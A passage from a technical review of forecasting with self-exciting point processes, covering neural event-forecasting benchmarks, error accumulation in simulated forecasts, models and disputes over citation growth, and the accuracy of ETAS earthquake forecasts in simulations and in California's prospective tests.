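In the running example, the expected count for the coming month has a typical error of 4.4 events, compared with 5.7 for the long-run average. Even with the true model, a single simulated future has a typical error of 6.2, which is worse than the long-run average. In general, a single simulated future is more accurate than the long-run average only if the history explains more than half of the variance, as it does for the coming month at n = 0.95. Averaging many simulated futures brings the error down to nearly that of the expected count.

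*Realism VS Accuracy* (2026) separates how plausible a forecast of an event sequence looks from how close it comes to the actual continuation. It includes statistical baselines, diffusion models and predictive networks.

### Newer models and what they were compared with

*Unified Flow Matching for Long Horizon Event Forecasting* (Shou, 2025) forecasts 20 events at once. The model starts with random event types and random gaps between events, and a neural network moves them step by step towards a realistic sequence. In tests on six datasets, it had the lowest transport distance on four and the smallest typical gap error on all six. On Amazon reviews, the gap error was 0.35, against 0.46 for the best competing model. All seven competing models were learned, so these gains don't show an advantage over a simple average.

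Two features limit what the test can show about long horizons. First, the model treats future events as independent of one another once the history is known, which Shou acknowledges as a limitation. In a self-exciting process, a short gap makes the next gap likely to be short too, so a forecast that ignores this link would understate the spread of their total. Second, the results barely depend on the horizon. Shou reports clearly better accuracy for shorter forecasts, but on three of the six datasets the gap error was slightly larger for 10 events than for 20. Transport distance roughly halved, as expected for a sum over half as many events.

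*Efficient Temporal Point Processes via Monotone Alternating Splines* (Wan, Kong and Zhou, 2026) models the cumulative intensity, the integral of λ over time. It joins smooth rising curves for the period soon after an event and uses a simple formula for later times. Some of its tests use simulated Hawkes processes, for which the best achievable score can be calculated, but the paper doesn't report that score.

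On one of these processes, the spline model had a log score of 1.81 for the next event, compared with 1.65 for a fitted Hawkes model and 1.01 for a Poisson model. No model can outscore the true process on average, so a Hawkes model with the right kernel and parameters should have at least matched the spline model. The fitted Hawkes model's score therefore shouldn't be taken as the best possible. Despite the large differences in log score, the models' typical errors in predicting the time of the next event were similar, at 2.31, 2.37 and 2.39 respectively.

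For longer forecasts of the same process, Wan and colleagues left out both classical models and compared the spline model with three rivals, all neural networks. The spline model's error was 8% lower than the best rival's at 3 events ahead, 17% lower at 5 and 20% lower at 10. Without a classical model in the comparison, the widening lead may mean that the spline model forecasts well or that its rivals' forecasts worsen quickly.

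*In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models* (2025) pretrains one network on many simulated point processes, then adjusts it to each real dataset. The adjusted network performed best among the learned models compared at every horizon tested. *EVIL* (2026) uses a language model to evolve a short, readable forecasting rule. It compares the rule with much more complex networks in forecasts of 20 events, and its baselines include a classical Hawkes fit.

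### How errors build up in step-by-step forecasts

Most event models predict only the next event. For a longer forecast, they add the predicted event to the history and predict again, so any error becomes part of the input for the next step. How much this harms the forecast depends on what the forecaster adds to the history.

Simulation preserves the right amount of variation because it draws each event at random before feeding it back into the model. Feeding back the average or most likely next event loses that variation. If a forecaster for the running example always places the next event after the expected gap, the events become evenly spaced at about 8 a month, whereas the true average is 10 and real sequences have bursts and lulls. The parameters are exactly right, so this error comes entirely from replacing random gaps with average ones.

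Karpukhin and Savchenko report in *Detecting the Future* that step-by-step forecasts from learned models also typically converge to constant or repetitive outputs, and they propose forecasting all events at once. Karpukhin and colleagues compared the two approaches in the first version of their benchmark. Step-by-step models predicted the types of later events with more confidence, although later events are harder to predict. Models that forecast several events at once predicted later types with less confidence, as they should. Forecasting several events at once usually gave better results on the two social-network datasets, while step-by-step forecasting was generally better on the other three.

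Correct simulation does not remove errors in the fitted model. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) proves a limit on how fast the effect of such errors can grow as the forecast extends further ahead. Its model forecasts next week's disease counts in each region from past counts, draws random counts from that forecast, and uses them to forecast the following week. Like a Hawkes model, it lets past events change the expected number of future ones, though it is not a Hawkes model itself.

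Huang measures error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the fitted and true models give to the same set of outcomes. If this distance is 5%, a 95% interval from the fitted model contains the actual outcome at least 90% of the time. Adding up the errors of each step gives an upper limit on the distance that grows in proportion to the horizon. Huang instead adds up the true model's average log-score advantage at each step, which works because the log-probability of a whole path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. The distance is at most the square root of half this sum, so the limit grows only with the square root of the horizon.

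In the running example, suppose the fitted intensity is always 5% too high. By the same reasoning, the distance between the fitted and true distributions is at most 8% after one month and 27% after a year, whereas adding up the monthly limits would give more than 90%. Feedback amplifies the error, so the expected count for the year is 20% too high, but the true count varies so much that the two distributions still largely overlap.

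Huang's limit concerns the error in the forecast distribution, not the spread of outcomes, which can be wide even with a perfect model. It also assumes that the average error per step doesn't grow with the horizon. In a supercritical process, the same percentage error in the intensity affects more and more events, so the error in the forecast distribution can grow much faster.

Huang tested the model on weekly reports of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures from 1999 to 2024. The model was clearly better than persistence, a baseline that carries recent counts forward. Its weighted interval score (lower is better) was only 0.6% to 1.0% lower than that of a group of three neural networks that forecast all horizons directly, and the difference was distinguishable from chance for only one disease. In development tests, a version of Huang's model that forecast all horizons directly did worse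 at every horizon than step-by-step simulation.

The 95% intervals for national totals were too narrow, however, and contained only 81% to 92% of outcomes. The model assumes that, given the past, the prefectures' counts in the same week are independent, but in the data they tend to be high or low together. The square-root limit on forecasts several weeks ahead relies on the same assumption, so it doesn't keep these intervals from being too narrow.

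## Citations and the limit of two to three years

Golosovsky's claim that feedback limits citation forecasts to two or three years is based on a detailed model of how researchers choose their references. The data behind the model can be used to check how much of the uncertainty comes from feedback.

### How one citation leads to another

Golosovsky and Solomon (2016), in *Growing complex network of citations of scientific papers*, start with how an author compiles a reference list. The author finds some papers directly, in journals or databases, then reads their reference lists and copies some of the entries. A citation counts as indirect if the citing paper also cites another paper that cites the same source, and as direct otherwise. In 21 articles from *Physical Review B*, about 35% of references were direct and the rest indirect.

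The expected number of citations in year t after publication is then

λ(t) = η·m(t) + the contributions of all earlier citations

The paper's fitness η is the number of direct citations it would gain over 30 years. The ageing function m(t), which is the same for all papers from one field and year, spreads these citations over time. It peaks about two years after publication and then declines slowly. The first term is a background rate that fades as the paper ages, and the second is the feedback. An earlier citation's influence is strongest in its second year and almost gone by the fifth.

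Feedback grows stronger as a paper gains citations. Golosovsky and Solomon traced the citations of three papers with about 100 each. A later author who cited one paper from the first group of citing papers had a 5.4% chance of also citing the original. The chance rose to 28% if the author cited two of them and 57% if the author cited three. Later authors are more likely to meet a highly cited paper in several reference lists, so each of its citations leads to more new ones.

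A simplified version of the model, which fitted the data almost as well, has the feedback term

(1 + 0.82·log₁₀K)·(0.09k₁ + 0.19k₂)

where K is the total number of citations so far and k₁ and k₂ are the counts for the two most recent years. Adding up the coefficients gives a branching ratio n of about 0.28 for a paper with one citation, 0.51 with 10, 0.74 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. Papers with more than about 700 citations after 25 years showed no sign of levelling off, and Golosovsky and Solomon call them runaways.

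The 65% share of indirect references is an upper limit on copying. Golosovsky and Solomon point out that an author may find both papers independently, because recent papers on a subject usually cite its classic studies.

### What the 1984 papers showed

For their first model, Golosovsky and Solomon followed the 40,195 physics papers from 1984 year by year. They grouped papers with the same number of past citations and counted the new citations each paper gained in the following year. For papers with few past citations, the variance-to-mean ratio of the new counts was close to 1, as in a Poisson process. For papers with more than about 60, the ratio was well over 1.

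The counts for successive years were also correlated, and the correlation followed

c = (k + 3)/(k + 60)

This gives 0.19 for papers with 10 citations, 0.53 for 60 and 0.95 for 1,000. They therefore forecast a paper's next count as c times its own count last year plus 1 − c times the average for its group. Simulations with this rule closely reproduced the distribution of citations in later years, but simulations without the correlation did not.

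Golosovsky and Solomon interpreted the dependence on last year's count as self-excitation, but hidden differences between papers would produce the same pattern. Suppose that papers with k citations gain k/10 on average in the next year, and that their true rates vary around this average with a standard deviation of 41% of it. Suppose also that last year's count has no effect on these rates. The variance-to-mean ratio is then 1 + k/60, and the correlation between years is k/(k + 60), almost exactly the measured formula. If the hidden rates follow a gamma distribution, the best forecast is the same weighted average.

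The distribution of citations can't settle the matter either, because the first model and the 2016 model both fitted the yearly distributions very well, though only the 2016 model let fitness vary between papers. Fitness varied widely in that model, with a paper one standard deviation above the median (on a logarithmic scale) having three times the median fitness. Golosovsky and Solomon concluded from it that the long tail of highly cited papers comes mostly from differences in fitness.

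Correlations between years further apart would be more informative, since they should fade if they come from feedback but not if they come from lasting differences. Silva, Tandon and colleagues (2019), in *Recency predicts bursts in the evolution of author citations*, measured these correlations for authors instead of papers. The correlation between an author's monthly citation counts fell slowly as the gap between months grew, and faster for highly cited authors. A model using only each author's citations from the previous 12 to 24 months reproduced the distributions of total citations and of sudden jumps from 1950 to 2010. Constant differences between authors can't explain a falling correlation, but changes in an author's output and its quality over the years might. Silva and colleagues consider predicting individual careers an open problem.

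### Papers that started alike

The main evidence for the limit of two to three years comes from Golosovsky and Solomon's *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012). They selected the 89 physics papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, these papers had between 40 and 2,254 citations.

The paper with 40 citations was a computer study of a model of magnetism. The one with 2,254 introduced the embedded-atom method for calculating the properties of metals. The second most cited, on supercooled liquids and glass, had 798. A forecaster could not have distinguished these papers by an early count of 30 citations.

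However, Golosovsky and Solomon judged the contribution of chance to the divergence "not dominant" and described the growth of the most cited papers as almost deterministic, with a correlation above 0.9 between successive years. The yearly counts of individual papers fluctuated little around smooth curves, and the curves differed from paper to paper.

### How far chance alone can push a paper

Golosovsky later measured the effect of chance by simulation. He gave 4,000 papers the same fitness, simulated their citations over 25 years, and repeated this for different levels of fitness. All differences between papers in the same run therefore came from chance, including chance amplified by feedback.

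The table gives his approximate ranges and the 10th and 90th percentiles for papers. The last column gives the same percentiles for a Poisson process.

| Expected citations after 25 years | Approximate range | Lowest and highest 10% | Lowest and highest 10% without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 20 | below 3, above 18 | below 6, above 14 |
| 100 | 50 to 130 | below 54, above 135 | below 87, above 113 |
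| 1,000 | 700 to 1,200 | below 680, above 1,150 | below 960, above 1,041 |

Feedback makes the range about three times as wide for a paper with 100 expected citations and almost six times as wide for one with 1,000. But the range narrows relative to the total as the expected count rises. A forecaster who knew at publication that a paper's fitness implied 1,000 expected citations could forecast its total 25 years ahead to within about 20% most of the time.

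Golosovsky illustrates the overlap between luck and quality with two companion papers that Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published in 1966. The papers had nearly identical titles and appeared in the same journal issue, but with the two names in opposite order. By 2018 the paper with Lewontin's name first had about 900 citations and the other about 500. In the simulation, two papers of equal fitness have about a 10% chance of ending up this far apart. Golosovsky attributes the gap to Lewontin being better known in 1966, which would be a hidden difference unrelated to the papers' content.

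### Testing the claim

The simulated spread is much smaller than the actual spread among the 89 papers. If all 89 had the same fitness and an expected total of 100 citations, the most cited would end up with about 6 times as many citations as the least cited, but it actually had 56 times as many.

Papers with equal early counts can differ in fitness, which explains part of the gap. By Golosovsky's calibration, 30 citations in the first three years correspond to about 11 direct ones, and a count of 11 has a chance error of about 30%. In his simulations the expected total grew as fitness to the power 1.3, so a 30% error in fitness becomes an error of about 40% in the total. Including this error raises the expected factor from 6 to about 14, still well short of 56 and below the 20 that remains without the embedded-atom paper. On a logarithmic scale, the simulated chance would account for only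 about a quarter of the variance among the 89 papers.

These rough figures assume a bell-shaped distribution of the logarithms, but they still show that most of the divergence needs another explanation. Golosovsky nevertheless cites this study as the measurement that illustrates the limit.

Golosovsky's paper also gives two to three years as the time needed to estimate a paper's fitness from its citations. This is the length of citation record the estimate requires, and it doesn't limit how far ahead the model can forecast. Golosovsky estimates fitness from the first three years and uses the model to calculate total citations after 25 years.

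In one sense, the model does imply a limit of a few years. If the feedback strength is held constant and k₁ and k₂ are the counts for the two years before the forecast year, the relaxation time is about 2.5 years for a paper with 10 citations and 5.6 years for one with 100. A lucky year is therefore weak evidence of the yearly rate a decade later. But the lucky citations still count towards the total, and the early record is still evidence of the paper's fitness, which affects the rate for as long as the paper is cited.

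### What else could drive similar papers apart

Hidden differences between papers are the simplest explanation for smooth curves that separate steadily. A new method that thousands of later researchers can use has a larger potential audience than a result that settles one question, even if both attract the same attention at first. A single fitness number can't fully represent these differences, because papers may also age at different rates. All papers in Golosovsky and Solomon's model age in the same way, which may be why the real paths of papers with 600 to 750 citations spread out more than the simulated ones. The two spreads were similar for papers with 99 citations.

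Fitness can also change after publication. Golosovsky's model assumes that it stays constant, and he acknowledges that this fails for "sleeping beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then become popular. He also shows that fitness depends on what other researchers do later. Researchers in a new field have few earlier papers to cite, so if the field expands quickly, its first papers gain many citations. He reproduced the average early citations in six areas of physics, including string theory and carbon nanotubes, from the number of papers published in each area. But nobody making a forecast knows how many papers a field will produce in the next ten years.

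A third possibility is that feedback grows stronger with each citation and carries a lucky paper past a tipping point. In *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2018) write that an ordinary paper that gains extra citations "by pure chance" can become a seminal one. In their 2016 paper, they had doubted that their model could produce strong bursts from small fluctuations, because the influence of each citation fades quickly.

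The 2019 simulation supports the second view. In a Hawkes process with constant feedback, expected citations would be proportional to fitness. In the simulation they grew as fitness to the power of 1.3, which indicates that the feedback strengthened. Even so, chance changed the total for a paper with 1,000 expected citations by only about 20%. Strengthening feedback mainly enlarges the effect of differences in fitness, so a paper with twice the fitness gets about 2.5 times the citations.

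The evidence therefore favours differences in fitness and ageing, together with later changes in a field, over amplified luck, but it does not show how much each contributes. Measuring that would require estimating each paper's fitness from something other than its citations, such as expert ratings made at publication.

### The Wang–Song–Barabási model

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, reached a far more optimistic conclusion with a model that also contains positive feedback. The chance that a paper gains another citation is proportional to its fitness, to its citations so far, and to an ageing factor that rises and then falls. The expected number of citations by time t is

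c(t) = 30·(e^(F·A(t)) − 1)

Here F is the paper's relative fitness, and A(t) rises from 0 at publication towards 1 as the paper ages. Each paper has two more parameters, which set when A(t) rises and how gradually. The 30 is the typical length of a reference list. The paper's final citation total is 30·(e^F − 1), which is about 52 for F = 1 and 499 for F = 2.87, the fitted value for one paper.

The citation count grows like the birth process described earlier, except that ageing gradually stops the growth, so chance has a limited effect. The quantity that multiplies is the count plus 30. A forecast made at 30 citations therefore starts from 60, and the error due to chance can never exceed 1/√60, or 13%, of the final count plus 30. If the model is right, nearly all the uncertainty in a long-range forecast comes from F and the two ageing parameters.

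Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations to papers published in *Physical Review* in the 1960s. After another 25 years, the citation counts of 93.5% of the papers were within the forecast range. That is good coverage, though the ranges may have been too wide to be useful. Three older growth models underestimated the citations of more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

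They also compared papers with fitness close to 1 from three very different journals. The citation counts of these papers converged over 20 years, whereas those of papers with equal counts after two years diverged. This agrees with the divergence of the 89 papers and supports the idea that papers with similar early counts can have lasting differences. Some of the convergence is expected, though, because the fitness values came from the same citation histories.

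### The dispute over its forecasts

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and found that the model gave unreasonable parameters and enormous errors for 14.75% of papers. F was above 10 for these papers, which implies that each would eventually receive more than 660,000 citations. They reported that the forecasts were worse overall than using a paper's short-term citation count as the forecast of its long-term count.

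*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the original team and a colleague, argues that the errors came from overfitting, which standard methods can prevent, and reports that the model beat the simple forecast with or without such treatment. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, objected separately that the derivation of the formula contains a mistake. That objection doesn't bear on how well the fitted curve forecasts.

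Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014) applied the remedy in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*. They treated each citation as a random event and estimated how fitness varies across the collection of papers. They then used this distribution as a prior, which pulls an implausibly high fitness estimate for one paper back towards those of the others.

They tested it on papers with more than 10 citations in their first five years, using ten years of data for each paper. Without the prior, the model did well on most papers, but a handful of very large errors raised its average error. With the prior, it had the lowest average error in all three collections, and its advantage over two regression methods grew with the forecast horizon, which extended to 20 years. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, because the growth curve was useful but fitting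 three parameters to a few years of one paper's citations was unreliable.

For the 1960s *Physical Review* papers, the average error over the first ten forecast years was about 8% of total citations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the total includes the ten years of citations the forecaster had already seen. For a paper that had almost stopped being cited, a forecast of no further citations might also have a small percentage error, but Shen and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with that baseline.

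### Forecasts forty years ahead

Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, examined 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 that had at least 10 citations in their first five years, about a fifth of all papers in the journals studied. They fitted the Wang–Song–Barabási model to the first ten years of citations and forecast total citations 50 years after publication. They then sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation histories.

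| Citation history | Share of papers | Best forecast of the 50-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest (over half of all citations within two years) | 36% | No further citations |
| Early (about 24% within two years) | 35% | Wang–Song–Barabási model |
| Slow (14% within two years) | 20% | Wang–Song–Barabási model |
| Latest (7% within two years) | 8% | Wang–Song–Barabási model, with an average error of about 40% |

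Reia and Fontanari judge the model remarkably good for the first two groups, which make up 71.5% of the papers. In the other three groups, its forecasts 40 years ahead beat the baseline of no further citations. This contradicts a general limit of two to three years, at least for papers with a ten-year record and a fair number of early citations. The model's advantage could be smaller against a stronger baseline that multiplies each paper's ten-year count by the average growth of similar papers.

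The forecasts were worst for the latest group, whose papers each had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth by citations after 50 years. After two years, their citation counts looked no different from those of the other groups. A forecaster at year ten could not have known which group a paper would belong to, because the papers were sorted using all 50 years of data. Golosovsky wrote that the model works best for highly cited papers, but over this longer period it did not.

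The model fitted the latest group poorly even when Reia and Fontanari gave it the full 50 years of data, so its growth curve has the wrong shape for these papers. Wang and colleagues had already identified two kinds of citation history that the model can't produce. Papers on superconductivity had a second wave of citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, and citations of work by the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged. In both cases, new research elsewhere led people to cite the older papers, much as work in finance helped to do for Hawkes's 1971 paper.

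### A spread that grows slowly

If feedback made forecasts collapse after two or three years, papers that were similar at first should drift apart rapidly. Okamura (2025), in *Hidden memory and stochastic fluctuations in science*, measured how quickly the spread grows among 39,106 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2001. The standard deviation of the logarithm of yearly citations grew as

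t^H, with H about 0.13

where t is the number of years since posting. Papers from other years between 1995 and 2006 gave values of H from about 0.08 to 0.15. At 0.13, doubling a paper's age increases the spread by only 9%, and the spread in year 25 is about 1.5 times that in year 1. An ordinary random walk has H = 0.5, which would make it five times as large.

In Okamura's model, each paper's citation rate is an average curve multiplied by a random factor. The logarithm of that factor follows fractional Brownian motion, a random walk whose steps depend on earlier ones. For H below 0.5, a rise tends to be followed by a partial fall. The variance of the rate, divided by the square of its mean, is

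e^(β²t^(2H)) − 1

where β sets the size of the fluctuations. With β = 0.6, a typical fitted value, the standard deviation is 66% of the mean after one year and 114% after 25.

The model implies that early information loses its value slowly, with no abrupt change at two or three years. With H = 0.13, a paper's citation rate three years after posting explains 41% of the variance in the logarithm of the rate one year later, 30% three years later, 20% ten years later and 16% after 22 years.

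These percentages depend on the model, because Okamura measured the spread across papers, not the errors of individual forecasts. If papers differed only in lasting ways, the spread would stay constant (H = 0), so a value as low as 0.13 may mostly reflect papers keeping their relative positions. Okamura also regards 0.13 as an upper limit, since yearly totals smooth out faster fluctuations and make H look larger. Years without citations add further uncertainty. Because zero has no logarithm, Okamura replaced it with a tiny positive number and assumed the resulting bias was negligible. But the logarithm of that number is about −35, compared with 0 for a single citation, so the result could be sensitive to how the analysis treats uncited years.

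## Earthquakes from days to years ahead

Earthquakes provide the strictest test of forecasts from self-exciting models, because seismologists have issued daily forecasts for years and compared them with the earthquakes that followed. The forecasts' accuracy depends on the horizon and on whether the target is the number of earthquakes or a single large one.

### The ETAS model

The standard model is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), which Ogata developed in the 1980s. According to Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it for official forecasts. Leaving out locations, its intensity is

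λ(t) = μ + Σ k·10^(α(mᵢ − m₀))·Φ(t − tᵢ), summed over all earthquakes before t

Here mᵢ is the magnitude of earthquake i, m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the model, and Φ is the power-law distribution of delays described earlier. The factor in front of Φ is the average number of direct aftershocks. With α = 0.8, an earthquake one magnitude unit larger triggers about six times as many direct aftershocks.

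The magnitudes of background events and aftershocks follow the same distribution, the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of what came before. An aftershock can therefore be larger than the earthquake that triggered it. Under this law, the chance of a magnitude of at least m is 10^(−b(m − m₀)). With b = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are a thousand times rarer than those of magnitude 3 or more.

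The branching ratio n is an average over all magnitudes and equals kb/(b − α). With n = 0.8, α = 0.8, b = 1 and m₀ = 3, a magnitude 3 earthquake directly triggers 0.16 others on average, and a magnitude 7 earthquake triggers about 250. If magnitudes have no upper limit, the number of direct aftershocks has infinite variance, so the earlier formulas for the spread of counts no longer apply. The forecaster has to take medians and percentiles from simulations instead.

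To forecast a large earthquake, the forecaster first calculates the expected number N of earthquakes of any size in the period. The chance that at least one reaches magnitude M is then approximately

1 − exp(−N·10^(−b(M − m₀)))

If 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are expected in the next five days, the chance of one of magnitude 6 or more is about 10%. In this model, past earthquakes help to forecast large ones only through their effect on the rate of all earthquakes.

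### Forecasting simulated earthquakes

Helmstetter and Sornette measured how well anyone could forecast if ETAS were exactly right. They simulated a catalogue of 200,000 earthquakes over 150 years, using the parameter values above and a background rate of one earthquake a day. They then forecast the catalogue with the same parameters, so only chance could cause errors. Every half-day they simulated 100 possible futures for the next five days and declared an alarm if the forecast rate was above a threshold.

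The catalogue contained 198 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, in 164 different half-days. A lower threshold catches more of them but keeps the alarm on for longer. The gain is the share caught divided by the share of time on alarm, so random alarms have a gain of 1.

| Time on alarm | Share of targets caught | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 21 |
| 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 39% | 3.9 |
| 20% | about 50% | 2.5 |
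| 50% | 65% | 1.3 |

Almost all the forecast skill comes from the busiest 10% of the time. Extending the alarms from 10% to 50% of the time caught 42 of the 100 targets missed at 10%, while random alarms would have caught about 44. Even the best alarms were mostly false. At the 1% level, roughly 1,100 half-days were on alarm, and only 35 of them had an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more.

The forecasts of overall activity had a similar limit. Helmstetter and Sornette found that about 20% of the five-day periods with more than 10 earthquakes a day followed a forecast of high activity. The others began with a strong earthquake when forecast activity was low. A forecast of high activity was almost never followed by calm.

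The largest earthquake in the catalogue, a magnitude 8.55, struck when the rate was close to average, and no forecaster could have anticipated it. Six earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more followed within 500 days, three of them in the first five days, and the rate was above average when each of them struck.

Large earthquakes in quiet periods can't be foreseen because magnitudes don't depend on past earthquakes. At five earthquakes a day, the chance of one of magnitude 7 or more on a given day is about 1 in 2,000, and nothing in the record distinguishes the day before it from other days with the same rate. At a branching ratio of n = 0.8, a fifth of all earthquakes are background events, which earlier earthquakes didn't trigger. Of the direct aftershocks, 37% are triggered by earthquakes below magnitude 4, which barely raise the rate.

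The gain at 1% alarm time rose with target magnitude, from 11 for magnitude 5 to 29 for magnitude 7. But random samples of the same number of earthquakes, regardless of magnitude, gave the same gain on average. The increase therefore comes from having fewer targets and doesn't show that large earthquakes are more predictable.

The alarms also worked just as well when Helmstetter and Sornette counted only direct aftershocks, although this badly underestimates future activity. An alarm depends only on ranking busy times above quiet ones, so a lower threshold can compensate for a forecast that is always too low. Forecasting the number of earthquakes also requires getting the overall rate right.

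### Stronger feedback and longer windows

Predictability rose with the branching ratio n because, as in the running example, stronger feedback makes recent events better predictors of future ones. In one-day forecasts with alarms active 1% of the time, the gain was 4.8 at n = 0.5, 8.9 at n = 0.8 and 18.8 at n = 1.

The exact gains are uncertain, because the main catalogue gave a gain of 18.9 at n = 0.8 with the same settings. But a second measure supports the ranking. This measure is the smallest achievable sum of the share of time on alarm and the share of targets missed, which is 1 for random alarms. It fell from 0.89 at n = 0.5 to 0.84 and then to 0.64.

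Forecasts for longer windows had less skill. The next table shows forecasts issued once per window for earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. The baseline for the log score is a constant probability equal to the share of windows that contained such an earthquake.

| Window | Gain with alarms 1% of the time | Log-score lead over the baseline, per window with a target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18.9 | 0.49 |
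| 5 days | 11.0 | 0.25 |
| 10 days | 7.3 | 0.12 |
| 50 days | 4.1 | 0.02 |

Many large earthquakes follow soon after another large one. When forecasts are issued every 50 days, the latest one usually comes before both earthquakes, so it lacks the information the first would give about the second. Issuing a new 50-day forecast every five days recovered some of that information and raised the gain from 4.1 to 7.2.

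At 50 days, the forecast's log score is almost no better than the baseline's, and for earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more the baseline scored slightly better than the forecast based on the median simulated rate. Helmstetter and Sornette still concluded that ETAS is much better than a Poisson process at this horizon, because it could predict tenfold changes in the total number of earthquakes. A model can therefore predict that the next 50 days will have many earthquakes, yet be almost no better than the baseline at predicting whether one of magnitude 6 will occur.

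### The disagreement with Vere-Jones

In 1998 the statistician David Vere-Jones reached the opposite conclusion using similar simulations with n = 0.78. According to Helmstetter and Sornette, he found that ETAS forecasts usually scored worse than those from a Poisson process with the same average rate.

Both studies gave each window a probability p of at least one target earthquake. The full score adds log p for every window with a target and log(1 − p) for every window without one. Helmstetter and Sornette argue that Vere-Jones based the conclusion only on the windows with targets, which rewards forecasts that are too high. Always forecasting 100% would get the best possible score on those windows.

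Suppose 10 of 100 windows contain a target. On those ten windows, a constant forecast of 50% scores −6.9, which is better than the −23.0 scored by the correct forecast, 10%. Over all 100 windows, the correct forecast does better, scoring −33 against −69.

A Poisson process benefits from this because it ignores clustering. The simulated catalogue had 2,003 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. If they had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 1,830 of the five-day windows, but they fell in only 1,172. The Poisson process therefore overestimated the probability of an earthquake in a window by more than 50%, which raised its score in windows with earthquakes and lowered it in the others.

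Helmstetter and Sornette are right that a fair comparison has to include the quiet windows. Other differences may also have contributed. In Vere-Jones's simulations, the number of aftershocks depended less on magnitude, which makes a catalogue less predictable. He also calculated p as the share of simulated futures with a target, whereas Helmstetter and Sornette put the average or median rate into the formula above. The average rate did well for the rarest targets but gave probabilities that were too high for common ones, because a few simulated futures with huge bursts raise the average even though each counts as only one window with a target.

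*The Entropy Score and its Uses in Earthquake Forecasting* (Vere-Jones and Harte, 2005) later reviewed the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. This score avoids the problem because it also covers the windows without an earthquake. The paper showed that the score also measures how predictable a model is in itself, and applied it to ETAS.

### One day ahead in California

Forecasts of real earthquakes are also subject to errors in the model and its parameters. In the most convincing tests, which are prospective, researchers finalize the model and issue the forecasts before the earthquakes occur. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tested 27 models this way in California from August 2007 to August 2018. The models produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts for earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

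In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compared these forecasts with the 597 earthquakes that followed. About 95% of the models were consistent with the observed magnitudes, two thirds with the locations, and only a quarter with the number of earthquakes.

Recent history is clearly useful for forecasting earthquakes a day ahead. The natural baseline is a map of average rates that never changes. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) uses HKJ, the best such map in 15 years of prospective testing. In preliminary results for 11 models, the two best, both based on ETAS, had an information gain of about 2.0 over HKJ per map cell with an earthquake. If the gain is in natural logarithms, as is usual,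 they gave such a cell roughly seven times the probability that HKJ did.

The preliminary results also show why so many models got the number of earthquakes wrong. Most forecast too many in quiet times and too few during aftershock sequences. Two models had no usable information gain because they had forecast a rate of zero in cells where earthquakes then occurred.

Forecasting skill is much harder to measure for larger earthquakes because there are so few of them. The supplement to the study of 27 models lists only seven earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more between January 2013 and July 2016, and six between October 2016 and August 2018. The measured gains changed sharply with each new event. The study reports that models calibrated on smaller earthquakes did best, but according to the supplement, the advantage of four of them over otherwise similar models was not statistically significant.

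ETAS isn't always clearly better than other models that use recent history. *Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity* compared one-day forecasts from 2013 to 2017 and found that ETAS and STEP, another aftershock model, performed about equally well, although earlier analyses had favoured ETAS.

*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) made the California forecasts public, so researchers can compare new models with them. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for UCERF3-ETAS, a model that combines ETAS with long-term information about faults. "Pseudo-prospective" means that the researchers ran the model afterwards but gave it only the earthquakes recorded before each forecast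 day. Each forecast consisted of 100,000 simulations of that day.

UCERF3-ETAS had positive information gains over the older models in most periods. It forecast the number of earthquakes well during the sequence that followed the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in 2010. It did worse in swarms, which are bursts of earthquakes without a dominant main shock. During swarms, its gain over some of the more flexible models was zero or negative. Swarms often start when underground fluids or slow slip disturb a fault. This changes the background rate, and the change is hard to predict from past earthquakes.

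### Neural models against ETAS

Several neural networks had looked promising in earlier earthquake tests, but researchers hadn't compared them with ETAS. Stockman and colleagues point out that a widely used dataset for Japan left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. That period contains the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest recorded in Japan. The dataset also alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn about earthquakes in a test period from their aftershocks in the next training period.

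None of five neural models tested on California earthquakes outperformed ETAS overall. The test period always came after the training period. The neural models did best in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts but ETAS keeps it constant, and worst after large earthquakes. None of them used magnitudes, and some could use only the last 20 events.

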